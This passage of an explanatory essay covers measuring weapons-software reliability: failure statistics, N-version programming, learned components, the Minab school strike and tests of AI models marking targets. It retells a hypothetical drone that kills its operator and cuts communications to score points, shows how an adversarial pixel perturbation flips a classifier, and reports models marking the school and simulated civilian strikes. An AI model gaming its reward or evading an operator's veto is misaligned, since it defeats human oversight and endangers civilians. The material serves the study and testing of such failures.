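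The result follows if the prior gives every failure rate *r* the same weight. The chance of *t* hours without failure at rate *r* is e^(−rt), so after a clean record the weights are proportional to e^(−rt). The area under that curve, from *r* = 0 upwards, is 1/*t*. Multiplying by *t* therefore makes the total equal one. To find the chance of surviving another *s* hours, one averages e^(−rs) over these weights:

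*∫ t e^(−rt) × e^(−rs) dr = t / (t + s)*

When *s* equals *t*, this probability is one half. A battery that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50 per cent chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failure, a 95 per cent chance of running for another 53, and a 9 per cent chance of running for another 10,000.

The same reasoning applies to deployments. If every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, the chance of another thousand clean deployments after the first thousand is again about 50 per cent. The earlier calculation gave 90 per cent only because *p* was taken as known to be 1 in 10,000.

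A prior that gives every rate the same weight is quite pessimistic. It treats a rate of between one and two failures an hour as just as likely as a rate of between zero and one, which nobody would believe of a weapon that had passed its tests. Giving low rates more weight, in proportion to 1/√*r*, raises the 50 per cent to 71 per cent. If earlier tests were worth *b* clean hours under the same conditions, one can add *b* to *t*. The conclusion of "even odds" therefore depends on the prior, and is reasonable for someone who has the record and almost nothing else.

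### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems have to be far more reliable than this. Littlewood gives the requirement for an airliner's flight controls as one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testing for this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Even with 10,000 computers running side by side, the test would last about 34 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center set out this argument and then looked for ways round it. One is to remove faults one at a time, measure how the failure rate falls and extrapolate the trend. They tried this with data from six experimental programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued perfectly,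 the program would reach the target after 23 faults had been removed, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

Testers can also run the program faster than real time, but how much time this saves depends on how often the program receives an input. Butler and Finelli calculate that, if each test takes a tenth of a second, a program receiving ten inputs a second would need more than a million years of testing to show a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over ten hours. A program receiving one input a day would need 1.3 years. The battery's tracking routine runs constantly, but decisions about whether to fire are rare, so testers could simulate many of them quickly. They would also have to check every answer, which Butler and Finelli warn often takes longer than running the program.

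They conclude that engineers must either accept a lower target or give up on demonstrating reliability by experiment. Neither choice is comfortable when computers arm nuclear warheads, one of their examples of life-critical software. A lower target may be sensible for many other weapons.

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Ashmore, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that some defence software can meet such a target and that measuring its reliability is worthwhile. He is concerned with *fault trees*, diagrams in which engineers combine the failure rates of a system's parts. They rarely have a rate for the software, so they may enter an absurdly low one, such as 1 in 10³¹.

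In his example, a program and a mechanical part back each other up, and a third part has no backup. The mechanical part fails at a rate of 1 in 100 and the third part at 1 in 100,000. Engineers who assume the software is practically perfect will conclude that the third part causes nearly all the risk and spend their money improving it. But if the software also fails at a rate of 1 in 100, and its failures are independent of the mechanical part's, the two fail together at a rate of 1 in 10,000. That is ten times the risk from the third part, so the engineers have been improving the wrong part. They could have avoided this mistake with an estimate of the software's reliability that was right only to within a factor of ten.

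According to Ashmore, claiming a failure rate of one in a million with 99 per cent confidence requires 4.61 million successful tests. His team's automatic tester for a control algorithm already in service ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core machine would run that many tests in under eight minutes.

This is a good answer to the claim that software reliability can never be measured, but Ashmore sets aside mistakes in the requirements and interactions between software and people, which played a large part in the loss of the Tornado and the airliner. His method also needs test cases that match real use and an automatic way to recognise a right answer. For software that runs continuously, the 4.61 million tests become 4.61 million hours, which he admits stretches plausibility.

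### Several programs and a vote

Hardware engineers reach very high reliability by duplicating parts. In 1978 researchers proposed doing the same with software, under the name *N-version programming*: separate teams write several programs from one specification, and a vote decides between their outputs. If three programs each fail on one input in a million, and fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is about

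*3p² = 3 × 0.000001² = 3 in a trillion*

Testers can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a million. They could then use this argument to claim a rate of three in a trillion without further tests.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. The programming problem came from an aerospace company and resembles the imaginary battery. A program reads up to 100 radar echoes, checks 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version in Pascal. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the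 same faults from every version.

The researchers ran every version on a million more random cases and compared its answers with those of a carefully checked program. Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the cases, including two cases on which eight failed. If the versions had failed independently, about 127 such cases would be expected, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

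About half of the faults appeared in more than one version. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but can give wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Several overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for these mistakes. Some faults appeared in versions from both universities, so a shared teacher does not fully explain them. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes.

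Even if programmers have no influence on one another, their programs can fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard and that each program fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. Two programs fail together on a hundredth of the hard inputs, which is one input in 10,000. That is a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent, when they would fail together on one input in a million.

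Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the researchers accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper is fairly cautious. It covers one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and it states that the result does not show that the method never works.

The published counts give a rough estimate of how well voting would have worked. An average version failed on about 702 cases in a million. Among three versions picked at random, at least two failed on the same case about 37 times in a million on average. If the versions had failed independently, that number would have been about one. Voting would therefore have made failures about 19 times rarer, compared with more than 600 times under independence. That is still well worth having, and Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability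 of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, also call the average benefit in this experiment considerable. But nobody could have predicted the factor of 19 without running the million cases.

Butler and Finelli use the experiment to argue that testing can refute independence in programs that fail often enough to observe, but can't establish it in programs that almost never fail. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two of them fail together once in ten million hours, which is hundreds of times more often than independence predicts. A tester who ran the system for 100 years would still have about a 92 per cent chance of seeing no joint failure, and might well conclude that the versions were independent. Showing that the combined system is extremely reliable requires measuring the joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing a single program.

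AI coding tools have made extra versions easy to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents from five vendors. According to Shape of Code, the agents wrote 69 versions from the 1986 specification, 23 in each of three programming languages, and 21 versions failed the entry test. The researchers ran the other 48 on a million inputs.

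| Versions | Expected cases of joint failure | Observed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (1986) | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs seem to have failed less often than the students' programs, but in Pascal and Rust they failed together about 70 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. The almost identical counts in the three languages suggest that many versions shared the same few mistakes. The specification has also been public for decades, so it may have been in the models' training data. The experiment covers only one small problem, but it gives no reason to think that an army can get programs that fail independently by asking several AI models to write the same program.

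Voting among versions of a program gives no protection against a mistake in the specification. Three versions of the battery's program that correctly followed the specification would all vote to shoot down the crippled bomber.

### Evidence from before the record began

A clean record proves more when engineers already have grounds for confidence. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, software shuts down the reactor in an emergency. It was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Assessors had evidence from how the software was developed, from analysis of the code and from many tests. Littlewood reports a consensus that this evidence supported a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, but not one in 10,000. When engineers re-examined the safety of the whole plant, they found that the weaker claim was enough.

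The experts at Sizewell combined their evidence by informal judgement. *Conservative Bayesian inference* is an attempt to do this more rigorously. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend and assume the worst about whatever they leave unspecified. Ladkin and Littlewood mention one such method, which combines a program's operating history with evidence that it contains no faults.

A simple case shows how this works. Before the battery enters service, the assessors believe there is a chance *a* that its program has no fault capable of causing a wrongful shot. They claim to know nothing about how often it would fail if it did have one. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty program would get through *n* deployments without failing. It would get through 2*n* with chance *x*². After *n* clean deployments, the chance of another *n* is therefore

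*(a + (1 − a)x²) / (a + (1 − a)x)*

The assessors don't know *x*, so they choose the value that makes the answer as low as possible. Setting the slope to zero gives *x* = √a / (1 + √a), and the lowest possible answer is

*2√a / (1 + √a)*

If the assessors thought it 50 per cent likely that the program was free of such faults, the chance of another *n* deployments without a failure is at least 83 per cent. That minimum rises to 97 per cent if they thought it 90 per cent likely, and falls to 48 per cent if they thought it 10 per cent likely and 18 per cent if they thought it 1 per cent likely. The worst case at 50 per cent is a program that fails slightly less than once, on average, in a period as long as the record so far, which closely resembles the most troublesome fault in Bishop and Bloomfield's theory.

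So the method can do better than even odds, but only if *a* is fairly large and someone can justify its value. A mathematical proof of the code helps only if the specification is also right. A battery that is meant to fire at everything steep, fast and silent has a wrong specification, so its *a* should be zero.

Part of the case for using two systems also still holds if one of them may be perfect. Sizewell B has a main protection system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired backup. The pair can fail only if the main system fails and the backup is imperfect. Littlewood gives the example of a main system that fails once in 10,000 demands and a backup with a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect. Multiplying the two gives at most a one-in-a-million chance that the pair fails on a given demand.

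That multiplication also assumes independence, but of a more plausible kind. It requires that whether the main system fails on a particular day is unrelated to whether the backup contains a fault, not that two faulty programs fail on different inputs. An expert's estimates for the two systems may still be linked, for example if the expert is too optimistic about both. Burns and Littlewood extend the idea to control systems that must meet deadlines, assuming the deadlines are right. Engineers would check one channel mainly by measurement and the other by formal analysis, and Burns and Littlewood argue that for common designs of this kind the two estimates are also independent.

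An army could try this with the battery by adding a circuit that blocks any launch into an agreed landing corridor. The circuit might be simple enough to prove correct. It would protect the crippled bomber if the bomber kept to the corridor, but it would also protect an enemy missile there.

### "Proven in use"

Companies often want to use existing software in a new system because of its past record, and they call such software "proven in use". Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client whose operating system has run for about 100 million hours without a relevant failure. The client wants to put that number into the formula and claim a high safety rating. Ladkin and Littlewood say this generally won't work, because the formula holds only under strict conditions that operating histories rarely meet.

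One condition is that each run must start afresh, because otherwise hours from different runs are not interchangeable. A hundred Patriot batteries that each ran for eight hours and then restarted would have accumulated 800 hours without losing a target. Those hours would not have been evidence about a battery left on for 100 hours, as the failure at Dhahran showed. Ladkin and Littlewood think the condition suits protection systems that return to the same starting state after every use.

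The software must also stay the same. Littlewood recommends treating a repaired program as new and counting only the time since the repair, because there is no limit to the damage that a bad repair can do. This makes it hard to build a long record for weapons that receive frequent updates. If a battery's software changes every three months, no version accumulates more than about 2,200 hours. By the rule of three, even a perfect record over that time could not rule out a failure rate of one every 730 hours, or about once a month. Starting again from zero may be too strict if engineers can prove that a change affects only the maintenance screens.

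The pattern of use must also stay the same, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that "same" means identical rather than similar. They give the example of a program that switches into a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. If that combination never occurred in the old use but occasionally occurs in the new one, the program will occasionally fail, whatever its record. They also describe software whose developer had assured assessors that it did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Its hours of operation without jamming had not revealed this dependence, and an enemy can be expected to try jamming.

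The upper bound of 3/*n* also depends on people noticing and recording every failure. If they record only a share *d* of failures, the chance of a clean record becomes (1 − *dp*)^n, and the bound rises to 3/(*dn*). If they record only one in ten, the bound is ten times as high. Near misses should therefore count as failures. If the battery labels a friendly aircraft as a missile and an alert operator stops the launch, the software has still failed, even though no accident report will mention it. By this standard, the Patriots' close calls in 1991 should have counted against the automatic mode.

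These conditions fail most seriously in peacetime service. Suppose the battery has labelled a million objects correctly in peacetime, so that the upper bound on its error rate is 3 in a million. If one object in 100,000 was a damaged friendly aircraft with a dead transponder, the record includes only about ten of them. Ten correct labels are consistent with an error rate of up to 26 per cent on such aircraft. If they make up one object in a hundred in a war, the battery could mislabel about 2,600 objects in every million, nearly 900 times the peacetime bound.

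Counting hours is even more misleading than counting objects. If the battery has been switched on for 10,000 hours and has fought 12 engagements, 12 is the number to use in the rule of three for a claim about combat.

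## What changes when behaviour is learned and not written?

Programmers wrote every rule in the imaginary battery, including the one that labels anything steep, fast and silent as a missile. They could instead have had a computer work out a rule from examples.

To do this, they would collect perhaps 100,000 radar tracks and label each one "missile" or "aircraft". They would then take a program whose answers depend on a large set of adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, and let it guess. A scoring rule gives each wrong guess a penalty. The computer adjusts every parameter slightly in whichever direction lowers the average penalty, and repeats this until the penalty stops falling. In symbols, it looks for the parameters *θ* that make

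*[ℓ(f_θ(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f_θ(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f_θ(xₙ), yₙ)] / n*

as small as possible, where *x₁* is the first track, *y₁* is its correct label, *f_θ(x₁)* is the program's guess and *ℓ* is the penalty.

Nobody has written a specification for a learned component. The score replaces a statement of what the machine must do, and the examples replace the assumptions about the world. Engineers can still require the component to label 99.9 per cent of a test set correctly, but that average doesn't specify what the machine must do with any particular aircraft, and Zave and Jackson's argument needs a specification that does. AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* argues that there is no evidence that military AI complies with even rudimentary principles of safety engineering. Part of the reason may be that many of those principles start from a specification.

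Developers first train large language models, which write text and often interpret images, to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. They then train the models further on examples and ratings of good answers. Weapons have used smaller learned components for some time. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) cites the Russian Lancet, a drone that crashes into its targets and reportedly uses AI to find them.

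### When the score differs from the aim

Suppose one track in 100,000 comes from a crippled friendly bomber, and every mistake carries the same penalty. A component that labels all such bombers as missiles, and everything else correctly, is 99.999 per cent accurate. Training will hardly affect how it labels the bombers, because they contribute almost nothing to the average penalty.

Engineers can make some mistakes cost more than others. Let *A* be the penalty for shooting down a friendly aircraft and *B* the penalty for letting a missile through. If the chance that an object is a missile is *m*, firing has an expected penalty of (1 − *m*) × *A*, and holding fire has one of *m* × *B*. Firing is the better choice when

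*m > A / (A + B)*

If the penalties for both errors are equal, the battery should fire once the target is more likely to be a missile than a friendly aircraft. If the penalty for shooting down a friendly aircraft is nine times the penalty for missing a missile, the battery should wait until the probability of a missile reaches 90 per cent. Somebody has to choose that ratio, just as somebody had to choose how many civilian deaths to allow in a robot's attack. Somebody still has to make this choice when the rule is learned from data, but it may be less visible because it is now one number in a training script.

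A score can also reward an action that nobody thought to forbid. In 2023, Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a hypothetical drone that killed its operator, who kept interfering with its attacks on missile sites. The drone also cut the communications system. Hamilton seemed to be describing a real event, but Salon's *The military's big bet on artificial intelligence* (2023) reports his clarification that it was only a thought experiment, though he called the outcome plausible.

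Suppose the drone earns ten points for each site it destroys, and its operator vetoes three attacks in every ten. Over ten sites, it earns 70 points if it obeys and 100 if it kills the operator first. If the engineers add a 50-point penalty for killing the operator, that 100 falls to 50, and obeying earns more. But the drone can still earn 100 by cutting the radio link, because that has no penalty. The engineers would do better to enforce the veto with a hand-written rule outside the learned component, instead of with points. The rule could keep the weapon locked unless it receives the operator's code, so that cutting the link would earn nothing.

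### When the battlefield differs from the data

*Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a Task & Purpose article retelling a story from a book by Paul Scharre, describes a DARPA system trained to recognise people approaching a squad of soldiers. Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to supply training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. The system had learned what a walking person looks like, so it failed to detect people who moved differently or disguised their shape.

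*Distributional shift* occurs when a component learns from one mix of inputs and then has to deal with another. Hand-written programs have the same trouble when their operational profile changes, but it is worse for a learned component. A situation's share of the training data, *p*, also affects the component's chance of failing in that situation, *q*, because the component has few examples of rare situations to learn from. War then makes some of those rare situations common.

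Once engineers have thought of crippled bombers, they can add more examples of them, including simulated ones. Learned components have the advantage that they sometimes cope with cases nobody thought of. For example, one might have learned that missiles also have a smaller radar echo than bombers, and so spare the bomber, but engineers can't count on this. Scharre cautions that the field is moving quickly and that the Marines' success does not indicate what current systems can do.

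### When a small change flips the answer

Learned components can also react strongly to changes that a person would hardly notice. A very simple image classifier shows why. It multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a parameter, adds up the results, and answers "aircraft" if the total is above zero and "missile" if below. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, a typical parameter has a size of 0.01, and a picture of a friendly aircraft gives a total of 0.5.

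Random noise that changes each pixel by 0.01 has almost no effect, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. The total typically moves by

*√10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01*

An enemy who knows the parameters can choose the direction of every change so that none of them cancel:

*10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1*

The total falls from 0.5 to −0.5 and the model now classifies the aircraft as a missile, although each pixel has changed by only one per cent of its range. Real image models are more complicated than a single sum, but for small changes they often behave enough like one for this attack to work. This also explains why testing with random noise makes a model seem more robust than it is. The attack is harder for an enemy in the field, because paint and camouflage have to work from many angles and the model's parameters may be secret.

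A language model's answer can change with the wording of the request. It can also change by chance, because developers usually let these models choose among likely words partly at random. Unlike the battery's hand-written software, a language model may therefore give a different label when testers replay the same recording.

### Can investigators trace a learned failure?

Failures can be hard to trace afterwards in older weapons as well as in those whose behaviour is learned. The Patriot's clock fault came to light only because Israeli commanders had used data recorders. Nobody has established why the crew of the Vincennes believed that the airliner was descending, and the cause of the South African gun accident is still in dispute. In each case, tracing the failure depended on having a good record of events.

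Failures in learned components can be quite easy to investigate if somebody keeps the parameters and the exact input. Engineers can then reproduce the failure and, if the input is an image, cover one part at a time to see when the output changes. In the Marines' case, the explanation took one sentence because the organisers knew what the training data contained.

When a learned component fails, engineers usually can't find a faulty line of code. At Dhahran, they could point to the lost digits of 0.1, correct the arithmetic and check which other routines used the same number. For a learned component, the complete record of a failure may be billions of multiplications, all carried out correctly. Engineers may guess that more pictures of somersaulting people would have helped, but they have to retrain the component to find out, and retraining also changes parameters that affect everything else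 it does. Littlewood advises treating repaired software as new, so the retrained component would start with no track record. The popular claim is therefore partly true, but it applies better to repairing learned components than to tracing their failures.

Tracing also gets harder when a company supplies the model and an armed force uses it in secret, since neither may hold the whole record. After a missile hit a school in Iran, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role the company's Claude models had played, according to The Next Web (2026). He explained that Anthropic had no access to how the military used them.

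### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli offensive against Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Reports of the death toll range from 123 children to more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, but walls and separate entrances had divided the two for years. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that satellite pictures had shown a playground and sports markings well before the attack.

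The Pentagon has not published its investigation, and in November an official declined to discuss the strike because the investigation was ongoing. Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays Bloomberg's report and says two American Tomahawk missiles hit the school. A UN-backed fact-finding mission separately found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack.

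Officials mainly blamed outdated intelligence. The main American database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed some of the changes by 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. People also had little time to catch the mistake, because the administration wanted an overwhelming assault and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon had also cut the staff who worked on protecting civilians.

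The officials also criticised how some planners at US Central Command had used the Maven Smart System, an AI system made by the American company Palantir. It combines satellite images with other intelligence and helps planners choose and rank targets. The officials said these planners relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. According to a source cited by Bloomberg, the company has since built tools that search for such inconsistencies.

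These statements are compatible. If both are true, the specification had a gap, because the planners relied on a check that the supplier had never promised to provide. Meeting the requirement not to attack schools depended on somebody noticing that the record was old, and neither the machine nor the people did so. Similarly, the Patriot crews' supervision in 2003 added little because they had no information that the computer lacked.

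No public evidence shows that an AI system decided to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has said that people keep the final authority over what to attack. Claude was part of Maven, but Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes its role there as turning intelligence reports into plain language for officers and analysts. A database program with no learned component would also have passed on the old label. On present evidence, the Minab attack is better evidence about stale assumptions and hurried supervision than about learned software, though the full investigation could change that.

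Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, argues that the "red lines" promoted by leading AI companies focus on extreme cases, such as fully autonomous weapons, and so divert attention from the decision-support tools that these companies are helping to build. There is little evidence on whether these tools make strikes more accurate. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined the early use of Maven in American strikes in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose when the military introduced it, with no sign that Maven had reduced harm. This does not show that Maven caused the rise, because the number and type of strikes may also have changed, but it does not support the claim that Maven would make strikes more precise.

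### Fourteen models look at the school

Planners may have expected software to notice the school, and Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) offers some evidence on whether current AI models would have done so. Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov of Vals AI, a San Francisco evaluation company, gave commercially available models satellite pictures of Minab and asked them to mark military targets. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that the whole study covered 14 models from eight developers.

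The pictures were from 2024 and 2025 and showed the wall between the school and the compound. The models answered with map coordinates or boxes, and in some trials the researchers asked for only three targets. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, the school counted as marked if a box covered the building or a point fell inside its outline. A careless box around the whole neighbourhood would therefore count too, which seems fair, since a planner might act on it.

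Each model had 32 trials with a plain request. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of them, or 69 per cent, which was about twice the rate of any other company's model, according to NDTV. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna never marked it. The results changed when the researchers framed the same task differently, including for OpenAI's models.

Thirty-two trials are enough to distinguish 22 marks from none, but too few to estimate either rate precisely. The result for Opus 5.5 is consistent with a true rate of about 50 to 80 per cent. By the rule of three, a model that never marked the school in 32 trials could still mark it up to 9 per cent of the time. All the trials used the same school, so they do not show how the models would do on another.

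The figures also combine how often a model marks any target with how well it avoids the school, because a model that marks nothing will never mark the school. Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, marked at least one target in only 6 per cent of its satellite responses, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92 per cent. If that 92 per cent describes the same responses as the 69 per cent, about three-quarters of the answers that marked anything included the school. So Opus 5.5 nearly always did the task but was bad at the part that mattered most, which was avoiding the school. OpenAI's zero may partly reflect its models declining to mark targets. It does not prove that they recognised a school, especially as a different framing changed their answers.

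The jump from 6 to 92 per cent in about a year means that an army that had tested the older version would have learned little about its successor. Over the same period, the figure for xAI's models fell from 44 to 13 per cent. The researchers connect Anthropic's change with a new "constitution", a document on how Claude should behave that the company published in January 2026. The timing fits, but the two versions surely differ in many other ways. Anthropic did not respond directly to questions about the document's effect, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a syndicated Bloomberg article.

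Vals AI also ran two tests modelled on the war in Ukraine, mostly with computer-generated pictures. In one, models marked targets in views from drones, and they often chose civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers. In the other, models only had to report whether people were visible below a drone. Each positive report led to a simulated strike, and most models kept reporting after seeing the casualties. The models in this second test met their specification, which was the request, but the request left out what a decent observer would have considered.

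Anthropic called the results unacceptable. It said the examples were "very clearly" against its rules, that it bans users who do such things, and that today's most advanced systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. It pointed out that the test measured image recognition, not Claude's part in any real operation. OpenAI said it prohibits such uses of its public models and suspends accounts that break the rules. Both companies said they were preparing further safeguards. In September, Anthropic (2026) had mentioned new classifiers, which are automatic filters meant to block misuse of its models for surveillance and conventional weapons. However, no company's filters blocked any of Vals AI's requests.

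The study has large limits, most of which Vals AI states itself. It involved no weapon system, and the researchers never asked a model to decide on a strike. They did not measure accuracy in a deployed system or compliance with the law of war. They had no access to the versions that companies adapt for governments, and their set-up had none of the legal checks and human review that a real targeting process should include. General-purpose models are also too slow, and need too much computing power, to guide a weapon in real time. The study does not show that any of these models contributed to the attack on the school. It is evidence against the idea that planners could prevent another Minab simply by asking a general-purpose model to look at the pictures again.

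### Decisions over many turns

Planning goes on for days, unlike a picture test, which consists of separate questions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulations of conflict in which language models played nations and chose actions turn by turn. The simulations were set in three regions of the world and used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1.

He used four measures. The *civilian target rate* measures how often a model selects civilian objects, which the law of war forbids attackers to target. The *dual-use target rate* does the same for objects with both civilian and military uses, such as a power station. The other two are the mean and maximum *simulated non-combatant casualty value*, which quantify the civilian harm from the attacks a model selects.

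All three models targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. Their mean casualty values were 28.4 and 17.6, respectively. Drinkall concludes that an armed force that picks a model is also picking a level of legal and moral risk.

The mean casualty value also rose during the simulations, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. If this holds more widely, testing a model with isolated questions will underestimate the harm it accepts later in a crisis. Similarly, the fault in the Patriot at Dhahran did not show in a computer that had just started.

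These models are old by late 2026, and Vals AI's figures show how much models can change in a year, so Drinkall's numbers are poor guides to current systems. He does not claim that they predict how models adapted for military use will behave, or that every choice in a war has a right answer. The models also made their choices in simulations of nations, with nobody to overrule them. His method of comparing models before deployment may remain useful after the results are out of date.

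### Frequent on one input, rare over all

The 69 per cent is a *q*, the chance of failure in one kind of situation, and Vals AI chose Minab because a disaster had happened there. The overall error rate also depends on *p*, how common that situation is, so the figure does not mean that AI gets most targets wrong.

Suppose that one site in 1,000 is a civilian building on land that an army used to occupy, and that a model wrongly marks 69 per cent of those. On all other sites it makes one mistake in 10,000. The overall rate is then

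*(0.001 × 0.69) + (0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0008*

or about eight mistakes in 10,000 sites. A company could truthfully advertise this model as 99.9 per cent accurate, and a critic could truthfully say that it fails on most schools like the one in Minab. Nearly nine in ten of its mistakes would come from the one site in a thousand. If a force used it to check 1,000 sites in a day, it should expect to make about 0.8 mistakes, most likely at a building of that kind.

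Other single figures need the same caution. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, writes that generative AI makes up outputs, often with an accuracy of 50 per cent. In Anthropic's September tests, models could do some military and intelligence tasks that only a few highly trained experts could do before. Both statements can be true, because a model can do very well on one kind of task and badly on another, but neither gives an error rate for a war.

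The distinction affects how people should test. Testers who check 200 random sites have about an 85 per cent chance of seeing no mistake from this model. If they suspect that former military land causes trouble, they can collect 30 such sites and find the problem in an afternoon. Accident reports and near misses are valuable largely because they help testers guess where to look.

### Forecasting what testers have not seen

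Some failures will be of kinds nobody suspects, or will depend on details nobody knows to vary. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones and colleagues, February 2025) proposed a way to estimate, from a much smaller test, how often a language model will misbehave in wide use.

A language model has some chance of misbehaving on every request, even if its answer is harmless each time anyone checks. This chance is called the request's *elicitation probability*. Testers can measure it by making the same request many times. For a particular harmful answer, they can also calculate it without repeated trials, because the model assigns a probability to each next word. If the answer has five words and the model gives each a probability of 0.1, the chance of the whole answer is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

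The next step is to rank the requests from most to least dangerous and see how quickly the danger rises towards the top. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 test requests. In the measured rows, the chance rises from 1 in 10⁸ to 1 in 10⁶ to 1 in 10^4.5. Each tenfold step up the ranking shrinks the exponent by a quarter, and the forecast continues this pattern.

| Position of the request | Chance of the harmful answer | How testers know |
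|---|---|---|
| Worst in 10 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| Worst in 100 | 1 in 1 million | Measured |
| Worst in 1,000 | 1 in 32,000 | Measured |
| Worst in 10,000 | 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
| Worst in 100,000 | 1 in 340 | Forecast |
| Worst in 1,000,000 | 1 in 79 | Forecast |

An ordinary test that put each of the 1,000 requests to the model once would almost certainly find nothing. Yet a million requests are forecast to include one that produces the harmful answer about once in 79 attempts. Jones and colleagues transform each probability *p* into −ln(−ln *p*) and fit a straight line to the pattern, using only the most dangerous requests in the sample. The idea comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

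In experiments, the method worked fairly well at forecasting whether several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with making dangerous chemicals and attempts to gain power, would appear over up to about a thousand times as many requests as had been tested. This improves on the rule of three, which counts only the failures seen, so its estimate is the same whether or not the model came close to failing.

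The method still needs someone to name the behaviour in advance. It also assumes that the pattern continues beyond the data and that later requests come from the same mix as the test requests. An army could draw 1,000 sites at random from its peacetime files, measure how likely a model is to mark each civilian building, and forecast the worst case among a million similar sites. But the forecast would not hold for a war in a country whose towns look different, or against an enemy who chooses what the model sees.

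Later studies of models in military settings, including those by Drinkall and Vals AI, have counted errors in scenarios the researchers chose. No armed force seems to have published a forecast of this kind for a targeting system. Producing one would require access to the probabilities inside the model or a great many repeated trials, and a military customer could make either a condition of purchase.

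## When do rare failures outweigh routine performance?

Knowing how often a system will fail is not enough to know how much harm it will do, because failures differ enormously in cost.

To combine frequency and cost, engineers list the kinds of failure, multiply the chance of each by its cost, and add up the results. Over *n* deployments, the expected harm is

*n × (p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃ + …)*

where *p₁* is the chance per deployment of the first kind of failure and *c₁* is what one such failure costs.

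In a hypothetical example, an army deploys a system 100,000 times. Each deployment has a 1 per cent chance of a minor failure, which does 1 unit of harm, such as damage that needs a repair, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster, which does 10,000 units. The army should expect 1,000 minor failures, which do 1,000 units of harm in total, and one disaster. Disasters therefore account for about 91 per cent of the expected harm, although minor failures are 1,000 times as common.

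The chance that no disaster happens at all is

*(1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.37*

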